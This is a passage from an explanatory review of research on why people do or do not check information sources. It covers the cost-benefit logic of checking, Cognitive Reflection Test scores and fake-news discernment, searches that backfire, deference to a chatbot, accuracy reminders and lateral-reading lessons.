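The person applies whichever signal has the highest expected value. She may not do this consciously, and her estimates may be poor. If she thinks a search is unlikely to reveal anything, or a mistake would hardly matter, even a little effort is enough to stop her. The two theories are compatible. Kurzban and colleagues explain where the sense of effort comes from, whereas Shenhav and colleagues mainly explain how people weigh it against the benefits.

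Both theories fit the finding that students paid more attention to arguments about an exam they might have to take. But they can be made to fit almost any choice afterward, because a researcher can always suppose that the person valued something else highly. A good test needs to measure or change what people value in advance.

According to an older theory, ego depletion, self-control is a resource that runs down with use. In a 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues asked hungry students to eat radishes and leave freshly baked chocolate biscuits alone. These students later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for students who had been free to eat the chocolate. If the theory is right, a hard day's analysis should leave the statistician with less willpower for checking articles on the way home, whatever else she is doing.

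Many small studies seemed to confirm the theory, with an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations in a 2010 meta-analysis, but large replications did not. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues reported an effect of 0.04, not distinguishable from zero, in a joint study by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues found an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Defenders argued that the tasks were not tiring enough, and another replication with 12 laboratories did find a small effect. People may well get tired after hours of mental work, which these short experiments did not test, but there is little reason to think that a few minutes of effort use up a store of willpower needed to check sources.

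### When does a check repay its cost?

A simple calculation shows why people with good judgement might skip most checks. Let *p* be the chance that the default judgement is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* the number of minutes saved by finding it, and *c* the number of minutes the check takes. The numbers below are invented.

If the statistician doesn't check, her expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she does, she pays *c* and still suffers the loss whenever the check fails to reveal a mistake, so her expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is better when

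*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the sick-leave figure is wrong, a check would reveal this 80 percent of the time, and checking takes three minutes. Then

0.02 × 0.8 × *L* > 3

*L* > 187.5 minutes

The check is worthwhile only if a mistake would be worse for her than losing about three hours. An awkward moment with a colleague would be much less serious than that, but correcting the figure after she had put it in a report to the board could easily take a day.

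The threshold is very sensitive to the other numbers:

| Case | *p* | *d* | *c* (minutes) | *L* must exceed (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statistician on the train | 0.02 | 0.8 | 3 | 187.5 |
| She has a reason to be suspicious | 0.20 | 0.8 | 3 | 18.75 |
| She can check in half a minute | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 31.25 |
| She searches badly | 0.02 | 0.2 | 3 | 750 |

A fact checker and a historian could therefore care equally about being wrong and still make different choices, because the fact checker's search takes less time and is more likely to find something. The last row also shows how someone who lacks a suitable method can look lazy, because a person whose searches usually fail has less reason to begin one.

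The hardest number to estimate is *p*, because she has to guess it before she checks. Her guess will probably depend on the same cues that the check is supposed to test. A professional-looking page makes a mistake seem unlikely, which makes checking seem pointless, so she is less likely to check a page that imitates a respectable institute well.

The calculation also leaves out the time she spends noticing which articles to check. Suppose staying watchful adds five seconds to each article, and one article in 50 deserves a check. She then spends 250 seconds, or just over four minutes, finding each article to check, which is longer than the check itself takes. But a single check can help her several times, because what she learns about an institute will still be useful the next time she comes across it.

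Finally, *L* depends on whose losses count. If she repeats a false figure and her colleague relies on it, he may lose far more than she does. Someone who considers only her own time will check less often than is best for the people who hear the claim from her.

### How practice makes checking cheaper

Practice can reduce the attention a check requires by turning part of the check into Type 1 processing. Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published the classic experiments in two companion papers in 1977. Participants memorised up to four characters and then watched for any of them in a rapid series of displays. In one condition, targets never appeared as distractions. For instance, people always looked for digits among letters. In the other, the same letter could be a target on one trial and a distraction on the next.

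After enough practice with consistent targets, people could look for more characters, or search among more on the screen, with little extra difficulty. Targets seemed to attract attention by themselves. When targets were inconsistent, every extra character made the task harder, even after long practice. Practice can make a response automatic only if the cue requires the same response each time.

This suggests that practice will make some parts of judging sources easier than others. Trustworthy and untrustworthy organisations both use .org addresses, so practice can't make the address a reliable signal of either. But a reader can open a new tab every time she sees an unfamiliar organisation, and eventually the name may prompt the search without her having to keep the intention in mind. She would still have to think about what she found. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for librarians,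 argues that lateral reading ultimately depends on students using willpower in the moment. This is probably true of beginners, but less so of fact checkers who have done it for years.

The experiments used letters and digits, and people needed many hundreds of trials with immediate feedback. A reader might come across only a few unfamiliar organisations in a week, and "unfamiliar" is a vaguer cue than a digit, so her practice would be slower and less consistent.

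Automatic responses are also hard to undo. Shiffrin and Schneider trained people for 2,100 trials to find letters from one set among letters from another, then swapped the sets, so that the old targets became distractions. Performance fell below its starting level, and people needed nearly 1,000 more trials to get back to it. Students who have spent years learning to trust a .org address and a tidy list of references may have similar difficulty when they first learn to look elsewhere.

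## How far does analytic ability protect against false information?

People who do well on tests of reasoning are somewhat better at telling true news from false. The advantage is modest, though, and seems to depend on whether they can recognise something in the false claim as wrong. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge headlines. Only a few studies have varied the source or let people look anything up.

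### Reasoning scores and fake headlines

In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) tried to explain why people believe fake news, invented stories that imitate real reporting. In January 2017 they showed 802 Americans 15 true headlines and 15 fake ones, laid out as Facebook posts with a picture and the name of a website. A third of the headlines favored Democrats, a third favored Republicans and the rest had no political content. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale, then answered seven questions from two versions of the CRT. In a second study, 2,644 people rated 24 political headlines.

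Pennycook and Rand mainly measured discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, which they calculated from the difference between a person's ratings of true and fake headlines. Discernment correlated with CRT scores at .27 in the first study and .22 in the second. If both measures followed a bell curve, correlations of this size would mean that about 58 percent of people with above-average CRT scores also had above-average discernment, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. Age, sex, education and political views explained only a little of the link. It also held in the first study when the researchers excluded headlines participants had already seen, so high scorers weren't just better informed about these stories.

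Most of the advantage came from rejecting fake headlines. High scorers rated true headlines as slightly more accurate than low scorers did in some comparisons and about the same in others.

A third analysis suggests that high scorers judged headlines by their plausibility. A separate group had rated how likely each headline was to be true. High scorers were less inclined than low scorers to believe the implausible headlines, most of which were fake, and more inclined to believe the plausible ones. Fake stories written to spread on social media are often far-fetched, such as one in the study about a federal court in Pennsylvania granting the legal authority to remove Donald Trump from office.

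The claim that people who cycle to work take a third fewer sick days is plausible. If the same pattern holds outside political news, the statistician's reasoning skill could make her slightly more inclined to believe the figure, because it sounds like the kind of thing that is usually true.

### Discernment and response bias

Someone can catch more false headlines by getting better at telling them apart from true ones, or simply by distrusting everything. Researchers separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. It measures discernment as

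*d′* = *z*(share of true headlines accepted) − *z*(share of false headlines accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Response bias is the tendency to favor "true" or "false" as an answer, whatever the headline.

In the table, the first reader's figures match the average accuracy in a meta-analysis described below. The other two readers are invented.

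| Reader | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 69% | 33% | 0.50 − (−0.44) = 0.94 |
| Suspicious | 50% | 17% | 0 − (−0.95) = 0.95 |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 |

The suspicious reader rejects 83 percent of the false headlines, compared with 67 percent for the average reader. But she also rejects half of the true ones, and she is about as good as the average reader at telling true headlines from false ones. In a study that used only false headlines, she would have seemed more skilled than the average reader when she was only more suspicious.

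In their meta-analysis, *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled the raw answers from 31 American experiments, comprising 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people. They estimated how several factors were related to discernment and response bias. Their estimate of average discernment was 1.19, which is higher than the figure in the table above because their model allows for differences between people, studies and headlines.

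| Factor | Change in discernment | Change in tendency to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Higher CRT score | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| More formal education | 0.07 (unclear) | 0.10 |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | 0.10 (unclear) | 0.29 |
| Headline feels familiar | 0.16 (unclear) | 1.03 |

"Unclear" means the 95 percent interval around the estimate included zero. Sizes in different rows are only roughly comparable because the factors are measured in different units.

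People with higher CRT scores were more discerning and somewhat more suspicious. The effect on discernment was the largest of any personal characteristic in the model, ahead of party (0.42, favouring Democrats) and age (0.38, favouring older people). The kind of thinking the CRT measures therefore probably goes with better judgement of headlines, at least in the United States.

Education seemed to add very little, and more educated people were slightly more likely to call any headline true. This fits the Stanford study in which history professors trusted a misleading website. But the model controls for CRT scores, so its estimate for education would exclude any benefit that comes through better reasoning. In Pennycook and Rand's studies, education on its own had a small positive correlation with discernment (.13).

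Familiarity made people much more willing to believe a headline but didn't reliably help them tell true headlines from false ones. Only six of the experiments measured familiarity, and people may say that a headline is familiar because they find it plausible. Still, the result is consistent with the experiments on repeated trivia statements.

Nearly all of these experiments used equal numbers of true and false headlines. False news is much rarer in most people's feeds, and people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

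### Do able people reason in favour of their own side?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has argued that good reasoners use their skill to defend what their political group believes. On this view, more deliberation makes people more polarised, and a high CRT score should not protect them against a false story that flatters their own side.

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues. Some participants saw a small table of results and had to work out whether a skin cream had made a rash better or worse. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get it right. Others saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and in this group people who were good with numbers did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. If this is generally true, statistical training could help the statistician find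 fault with studies she dislikes while leaving her just as easily convinced by those she likes. However, Sultan and colleagues note that studies with large, representative samples have failed to replicate effects of this kind.

Pennycook and Rand tested Kahan's theory on fake news. In their second study, people with high CRT scores were less likely than others to believe fake headlines that favoured their own side, whereas the theory implies they should be more likely to. The correlation between CRT scores and belief was −.20 for Hillary Clinton's supporters judging pro-Democratic fake headlines and −.14 for Trump's supporters judging pro-Republican ones. In the first study, the correlation for Trump's supporters was only −.08, which could be due to chance but still wasn't positive. Participants were also better at telling true headlines from fake ones when the headlines favoured their own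 side. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for fake news mainly because they don't think enough.

Fake news may be too absurd to be a fair test, because even a skilful partisan can do little to defend an obvious fabrication. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, therefore added headlines that slant real events, such as "Trump Says Stupid Things On Fox". Of the 1,973 Americans who saw true, false and slanted headlines, some judged whether each one described a real event accurately and without bias, and others said whether they would share it. Higher CRT scores were usually associated with better discernment, and never with worse. High scorers were no more likely than low scorers to accept slanted headlines that suited their politics.

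Kahan also suggested that the original data showed that nobody falls for fake news. In *A light reanalysis of Pennycook, G., and Rand, D. G. (2018)*, the psychologist Tom Stafford checked this by counting how many fake headlines each participant had rated as accurate, and found that most had accepted at least some. Stafford also found that even the lowest CRT scorers had some ability to tell true from fake, including among stories that didn't suit their politics.

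More seriously, a person can be strongly partisan without showing any loss of discernment. A reader might accept 80 percent of the true headlines and 45 percent of the false ones that suit her party, but only 57 percent of the true ones and 21 percent of the false ones that don't. Her *d′*, which measures how well she tells true from false, is about 0.97 in both cases, yet she believes false headlines more than twice as often when they suit her party. According to *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?*, Steve Rathje and colleagues and, separately, Bertram Gawronski argued in later reanalyses that Pennycook and Rand had underestimated the influence of partisanship.

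The meta-analysis accounts for this by estimating response bias separately. People were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics, and this tendency was somewhat stronger among those with higher CRT scores (additional effect 0.16, 95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.24). There was no clear sign that a headline's fit with people's politics changed how much a high CRT score helped with discernment.

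A weak form of Kahan's claim therefore has some support. Able people seem to favour their own side slightly more than others do, while still being better at telling true headlines from false ones. Sultan and colleagues recommend treating the effect with caution because it is small and larger studies have not found it. It could also have causes other than a wish to defend one's party. People see more news that suits their politics, so familiarity may explain some of the bias. Someone who pays close attention to which outlets have been right before could also come to trust those on her own side more, for reasons that seem good to her.

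### Does the source make a difference?

In most of these experiments, people judged a claim and could largely ignore who was making it. Sultan and colleagues found that people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the source was shown (an effect of 0.44). The true headlines came largely from mainstream news organisations, so a familiar name was a useful clue. But Ross and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the source's prominence had little effect on whether people thought a headline was true.

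Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *The role of analytical reasoning and source credibility*, asked students to read six real and six fake news articles in full, for at least a minute each. Some students saw all twelve attributed to a source that other students had rated as credible, such as *The New York Times*, while the rest saw all twelve attributed to one with a low rating, such as True Pundit. The names had nothing to do with where the articles really came from, so trusting them could not help students tell real articles from fake ones.

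The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 292 students and then 357. Both times, students with higher CRT scores were better at recognising fake articles but no better at recognising real ones. The name of the source made no difference to how well students recognised fake articles, whatever their CRT scores. In the second experiment only, students with low scores were better at recognising real articles when they carried a respected name. The persuasion theories would predict this effect, but it didn't appear in the first experiment, so it is weak evidence that analytic people are less influenced by a famous name.

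Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that high scorers may have noticed faults in the articles, such as bad grammar or an odd style. They didn't test this, but it would fit Pennycook and Rand's finding about implausible headlines. In both cases, the reader can catch the falsehood by thinking about the text itself. The minimum-wage website in the Stanford study had no such faults.

Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová (2020), in *The Effect of Analytic Cognitive Style on Credulity*, gave 473 adults a personality profile that was supposedly their own. Half entered their date of birth and watched a mandala on the screen while the computer appeared to work out their astrological profile. The other half were told that their profile came from psychological tests they had just taken. In fact, everyone received the same twelve vague statements, of the kind most people think describe them well.

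People found the profile about equally convincing whether it was labeled as astrology or psychology. Those with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) found it less convincing, with a correlation of −.25. In a second experiment with 492 people, the label again had no effect on how accurate the profile seemed, and the correlation with CRT scores was −.20. Two methods of getting some participants to think more analytically both failed.

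There was no sign that labelling the statements "astrology" or "psychology" mattered much to anyone, even to analytic people, who might be expected to trust the psychology label more. But the statements were about the participants themselves, so they could compare each one with their own experience and had little need to rely on the source. A label would probably matter more for a claim that readers can't judge for themselves, which is when they most need to know whether the source is reliable.

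### When looking it up makes things worse

Able people could protect themselves by checking doubtful claims online, but searching can backfire. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (2024), by Kevin Aslett and colleagues, reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles, in some cases after being encouraged to search online. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles.

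The researchers recorded some participants' search results with a browser extension. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. Pasting a false article's headline into a search engine, for example, can bring up other unreliable sites that repeat the story. The historian who searched for "minimum wage.com" had a similar problem.

In the earlier calculation of when a check is worth making, the worst outcome of a search was a few wasted minutes. If a search can also make a false claim more convincing, people who search badly have even less to gain from it. This may not apply to the fact checkers, who searched for the organisation instead of the claim. In Aslett's experiments, the researchers prompted participants to search, so they didn't have to notice for themselves that there was something to check. Many of them still seem to have lacked a good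 search method, which analytic ability doesn't automatically provide.

### Deferring to a chatbot

People increasingly ask an AI chatbot instead of searching. In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people notice when a chatbot's answer is wrong. In the first study, 359 people attempted seven CRT problems, and two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot beside each problem. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, with hidden instructions from the researchers. For each problem, it randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short, confident explanation.

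People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its answer on 92.7 percent of the trials where it was right and 79.8 percent of the trials where it was wrong.

| | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The figure of 79.8 percent overstates the harm, since the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The drop in correct answers, from 45.8 percent without the chatbot to 31.5 percent, better measures how far it misled people. Those with access to it were also more confident in their answers, by about 12 points out of 100, even though half of its advice was wrong.

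The study measures how readily people defer to a confident answer. It can't show how accurate current AI is, because the researchers chose when the chatbot would be wrong. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a source that is usually right can be sensible. Participants also had no particular reason to suspect a trick.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". But following a wrong answer doesn't prove that a person accepted it uncritically. Some participants may have thought about the explanation and still followed the AI because they found it convincing, especially if they had already thought of the same answer.

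Analytic ability helped in the first study. Participants took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. With each standard deviation increase in score, the odds of following the chatbot's wrong advice were about a quarter as large. Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, did not reliably change how often people followed the wrong advice, although people with more of it consulted the chatbot less.

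This protection was inconsistent. In a second study of 485 people, some of whom had only 30 seconds per problem, neither measure reliably predicted who would follow the chatbot's advice. But when Shaw and Nave combined all their data, from 1,372 people, those who scored higher on either measure were more resistant to wrong answers. People with more trust in AI were consistently less resistant.

The third study tested whether payment and immediate feedback would make people more careful. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each problem whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other participants, but they still followed most of the wrong advice.

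People received the rewards and the feedback together, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The rewards made checking more worthwhile, and the feedback let people discover that the chatbot was unreliable, which gave them something specific to watch for. Readers rarely get such rewards or feedback outside the laboratory.

Fluid intelligence helped here partly because people could solve the problems themselves and compare their answers with the chatbot's. Someone who works out that the ball costs 5 cents has a good reason to reject a chatbot's answer of 10 cents. But the statistician couldn't work out by reasoning whether the National Institute for Commuter Health was independent. If she asked a chatbot, she would have to look at the sources it cited or find her own.

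### What does the CRT measure?

Much of this evidence depends on the CRT, and as the bat-and-ball problem showed, people can answer correctly without reflecting. Sultan and colleagues admit that it is unclear what the CRT measures. High scorers might put in more effort, or they might use better rules of thumb, such as paying attention to reliable sources.

In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) compared CRT scores with what people say they would do in more realistic situations. They asked 473 adults in Britain and the United States to write about two dilemmas. In one, the participant has paid a restaurant deposit for a friend's birthday dinner when another friend forwards alarming customer reviews that contradict the professional critics. In the other, a popular health influencer warns against a drug the participant's doctor has prescribed.

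Participants then took two short reflection tests. One was an existing four-question version of the CRT. The other had four new questions, because many people have already seen the old ones. Between 41 and 75 percent of participants recognised each of the old questions, compared with 5 to 32 percent for the new ones.

People who did better on the new questions were more likely to say they would check the worrying claim in certain ways. For each extra correct answer, the odds that someone planned to phone the restaurant were 1.52 times as high, which is equivalent to going from a 50 percent chance to 60 percent. High scorers were also more likely to mention official records of the restaurant's hygiene and official guidance about the drug. They were not reliably more likely to say they would check the sources the influencer had cited.

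But their scores didn't predict what they decided. High scorers were no more likely to keep the booking because of the better evidence, for example, and no less likely to act on the influencer's claim without question. This may be because the checks were imaginary. Participants could say they would phone the restaurant, but even an excellent plan gave them no new information.

The links between test scores and checking may be partly due to answer length, because high scorers wrote longer answers and longer answers mentioned more sources. The older version of the CRT predicted none of these results. The two tests correlated only moderately, at .36, and neither was very reliable. A finding about "reflective people" may therefore depend on which questions the researchers used to identify them.

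Participants were also asked to describe any checks they would make, which might have led some to think of phoning the restaurant when they otherwise wouldn't have. The headline experiments have the same limitation, since people who are asked how accurate a headline is can tell that its accuracy is in question. Sultan and colleagues included only experiments in which participants were asked directly whether the news was true, and left out decisions about sharing it. Participants in Shaw and Nave's studies also knew they had problems to solve.

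In Perkins and Tishman's terms, these tasks mostly measure ability and leave out sensitivity, because participants are told to judge the claims. Analytic people's advantage could therefore be smaller in everyday reading than in these experiments. It could also be larger, if they are also better at noticing when to be careful.

The most relevant evidence is a study by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, described by Weatherhead and colleagues, that compared Twitter users' CRT scores with what they had posted. Higher scorers shared more links to high-quality news outlets and fewer to misleading ones, even after the researchers allowed for political views and demographics. Nobody had asked the users to think about accuracy when they posted. But the higher scorers may have chosen good outlets to follow long before and then shared whatever those outlets published, without checking the articles.

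## Can reminders, training or habit close the gap?

Reminders, lessons and habits can all improve how people judge information, but researchers have mostly tested them on people who know that a judgement is coming. Reminders suit people who don't notice when to check, and lessons suit those who lack a method. A habit could make checking easier and help people notice when to do it. The hardest test for any of them is whether it still works weeks later, during everyday reading, when nobody has mentioned accuracy.

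### Reminders to think about accuracy

People often say they would share news that they wouldn't call accurate. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues showed about 1,000 Americans 36 political headlines, half of them false. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated true headlines accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones. The second group was only 6 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones, but 19 points more willing to share headlines that fit their politics than those that didn't. One false headline reported the arrest of over 500 migrants with suicide vests. Only 16 percent of Republicans in the first group rated it accurate, but 51 percent of those in the second said they would consider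 sharing it.

Yet when the researchers asked how important it was to share only accurate news, the most common answer was "extremely important". Pennycook and colleagues proposed that people care about accuracy but don't think about it while deciding what to share. To test this, they asked some participants to rate the accuracy of a single non-political headline before the sharing task. In two experiments, this at least doubled the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines, almost entirely because they became less willing to share false ones.

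In another experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants to rate the accuracy of each headline just before deciding whether to share it. They compared these participants with those who weren't asked about accuracy to estimate why people share false headlines. They attributed 51 percent of this sharing to inattention, because it disappeared once people had considered accuracy. Another 33 percent came from people who believed the headline, and 16 percent from people who would share it despite thinking it was inaccurate. A reminder can address the sharing caused by inattention, where people didn't stop to check. But the 51 percent figure may be too high, since people who have just called a headline false may be embarrassed to say they would share it.

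The researchers then tried a reminder on Twitter users. They privately messaged 5,379 people who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact checkers rate as untrustworthy, and asked for their opinion of one non-political headline. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources these users shared rose by 0.007 from 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 2 percent, or nearly 5 percent counting only days on which people would have posted links. The message affected what people reposted without comment but not posts where they added their own words, which fits the idea that it mainly helps when people aren't paying much attention.

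### How large is the effect, and how long does it last?

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, of misinformation, combined all 20 experiments that their group had completed on such reminders, with 26,863 participants. They put willingness to share on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the difference between true and false headlines:

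without a reminder: 0.396 − 0.341 = 0.055

with a reminder: 0.404 − 0.309 = 0.095

The difference grew by about 70 percent, but it was very small to begin with. Willingness to share false headlines fell by only about a tenth.

An independent team found a weaker effect. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated one of the group's experiments with COVID-19 headlines. They found no significant effect with 701 participants, so they recruited more, as their plan allowed, and found a small effect with 1,583 in total. People who had the reminder were 1.4 times as discerning in what they would share as people who had not, compared with 2.8 times in the original experiment. The researchers did not correct for analysing the data twice, so even this result is less secure than it appears. They suggest that people may have become better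 at spotting false claims about COVID-19 as the pandemic went on, leaving less for a reminder to improve.

The largest trials delivered reminders as advertisements. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports one trial that a team at Meta ran on Facebook and one that academics ran on Twitter. The Facebook users saw about three reminders in three weeks, while the Twitter users saw about three a day for at least eight days. The academics used 50 different videos so that people wouldn't learn to ignore the reminders.

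| Trial | People | Change caused by reminders | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 survey experiments | 26,863 | About 10% less willingness to share false headlines | The same session |
| Facebook advertisements | 33 million | 2.6% fewer recent sharers of misinformation shared any | One hour |
| Facebook advertisements | 33 million | None detectable | Three weeks |
| Twitter advertisements | 75,763 | 3.7% to 6.3% fewer active users who had shared low-quality content did so | More than a week of daily reminders |

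The 2.6 percent is a relative change. Of every 10,000 Facebook users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, roughly 220 would have shared some in the next hour without the advertisement, and about 6 fewer did so after it. This could matter to a company with billions of users, but an occasional reminder is unlikely to change an individual's reading habits. The effect also seems to fade quickly. In Pennycook and Rand's experiments, it was somewhat larger for the first four headlines than for the rest, though it lasted to the end of the session. Roozenbeek and colleagues found hints of similar fading.

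Reminders also work outside the United States, though not everywhere. In *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria*, they reduced the sharing of misinformation by 4.9 percent, while warning flags and links to related articles had no effect. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a 16-country study in which reminders improved what people would share in some countries, but not in those where more people believed the misinformation.

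The effect of reminders may also depend on people's politics. Researchers who disagreed about whether reminders work for Republicans analysed 21 studies together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. Reminders made Republicans more discerning in all 70 versions of the analysis, but one type, rating a single headline, helped them less than it helped Democrats.

### Who benefits from a reminder?

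A reminder can only help people use knowledge they already have. Pennycook and Rand found that reminders reduced sharing most for the headlines other people had rated least plausible. The correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the reminder's effect on sharing it was 0.77. Reminders also did more for people with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, although people who got every question wrong still benefited. Roozenbeek and colleagues found no such difference between high and low scorers. If Pennycook and Rand's larger analysis is right, a reminder gets at least some analytic people to use ability they otherwise wouldn't.

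A reminder might have led the statistician to ask whether the cyclists were healthier to begin with, but she couldn't have learned from it who paid for the research.

Brown and Gummerum (2025), in *Trust issues*, directly tested which sources young people rely on. They gave 375 participants in England, aged 11 to 20, pairs of web pages about octopus intelligence and antibiotic resistance. One page in each pair contained four errors, either typographical mistakes or false statements. The participants then answered questions on which the two pages disagreed, so their answers showed which page they had trusted. Some had first judged a set of real and fake headlines, as a reminder to think about accuracy, but this made no significant difference to which pages they trusted. Older participants relied on the accurate page more than younger ones did, especially when the errors were factual.

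A more specific reminder may do more. In *Good news or bad news?*, researchers warned high-school students that positive stories were especially likely to be false. The students became much less willing to share misinformation, but also slightly less willing to share true stories. Warning people about a specific feature gives them a new credibility heuristic, which will mislead them whenever a true story has that feature.

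It may also help to give the reminder at the moment of decision, so that nobody has to remember it. *I Think This News Is Accurate* tested a reminder that asked people to endorse a story's accuracy when they shared it. As a result, people shared less fake news and more real news. There is also some evidence that reminders work in feeds where false stories are uncommon and people might be expected to overlook them. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* describes an experiment with feeds in which 12.5, 20 or 50 percent of the stories were false, and the reminder still helped when false stories were in the minority.

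### Teaching people to read laterally

Courses in lateral reading try to teach the method that a reminder leaves out. Most are based on what Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers did.

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Sam Wineburg, Joel Breakstone and colleagues tested lessons in lateral reading across an urban school district. Teachers gave six 50-minute lessons as part of a compulsory government course, and the researchers compared 271 of their students with 228 in matched classes that had the usual lessons. The students who learned lateral reading improved significantly more at judging the credibility of online material. Their teachers were ordinary staff with some training, so the method doesn't depend on its inventors teaching it.

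Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, describe in more detail what students do after training. They studied 230 first-year students at an American university with open admissions. Four instructors each taught at least one class with lateral reading lessons and at least one without. Students who received the lessons spent three class sessions learning to look for trusted coverage of a claim, find its original source and investigate who was making it. They spent three more sessions practising on material about immigration, and had three online assignments.

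Before and after the course, everyone assessed four items, such as a photograph of supposedly mutated flowers near the Fukushima nuclear plant. They rated how much they trusted each item and explained why. To get full marks, students had to look for information elsewhere and reach the right conclusion.

| After the course | Taught lateral reading | Usual lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Average score per item (out of 4) | 2.22 | 1.15 |
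| Average number of items with full marks (out of 4) | 1.07 | 0.03 |
| Full marks on the fake-news item | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Full marks on the item about the source of evidence | 14.2% | 1.2% |

The gains were large relative to a starting point of almost no lateral reading, but 39 percent of the students who took the lessons didn't get full marks on any item. The students did worst on the type of problem closest to the statistician's, in which an organisation with an interest in the subject presents evidence. One example was a National Mining Association video about the importance of advanced coal technologies.

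Students who attempted more of the assignments did better, perhaps because they practised more or because they were more diligent to begin with. The researchers assigned whole classes to the lessons, not individual students, so other differences between classes could explain part of the gain. The scores came from written explanations, so a student who looked something up without mentioning it would have received no credit.

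Students' reports of their own habits are a poor guide to what they do. Before the course, they reported using the methods of lateral reading somewhere between "sometimes" and "often", yet only 7 percent got full marks for it on even one item. The early reports also didn't predict which students would learn the method from the lessons, since those who later demonstrated it had reported using it about as often as those who did not demonstrate it.

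### Do people use the method when nobody asks?

In these courses, the final test was much like the exercises. Brodsky and colleagues asked students how much they trusted each item, which alerted them to the issue of trust, and tested them only about two weeks after the last practice session. The results show that students can learn the method, but they are much weaker evidence about whether students would think of it while reading for some other purpose.

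Even a direct suggestion is often not enough. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* reports experiments in a simulated social media feed, where some participants saw a pop-up recommending the fact checkers' techniques. Of those who saw it, only 20 percent used the techniques when the source was unknown, and 6.7 percent did when they trusted it. Apparently, most people either decided that a search wasn't worthwhile or paid little attention to the pop-up.

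Paying participants for correct answers improved accuracy overall, whereas the pop-up helped only when the source was unknown. Participants who got both did better still. We would expect this if some participants lacked a method and others lacked a reason to use one.

Evidence from longer delays is less encouraging. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (2025) compared students whose teachers had included lessons on misinformation in subjects such as history and psychology with students who had no such lessons. Among those who had the lessons, ratings of true news rose from 3.62 to 3.88 and ratings of false news from 3.04 to 3.18. Among the others, the ratings rose from 3.38 to 3.61 and from 2.94 to 3.09. The two groups changed by almost the same amount, and the researchers found no long-term effect. The result shows why an immediate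 test isn't enough, though it doesn't show that lateral reading fades, because these lessons differed from the lateral reading courses.

A programme on health claims had a more lasting effect. Informed Health Choices taught secondary-school students in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda to judge claims about the effects of treatments. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* reports that 51 percent of the students said they used what they had learned "a lot". The researchers also asked them to identify and assess a claim they had come across in the past week. Students from schools that had taught the lessons were 16 percentage points more likely to assess the claim's reliability correctly, but fewer than a quarter of them managed the whole task. The task was closer to everyday life than a test with ready-made examples because the students had to find a claim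 themselves, although they still knew they were looking for one.

### Critical-thinking lessons and inoculation

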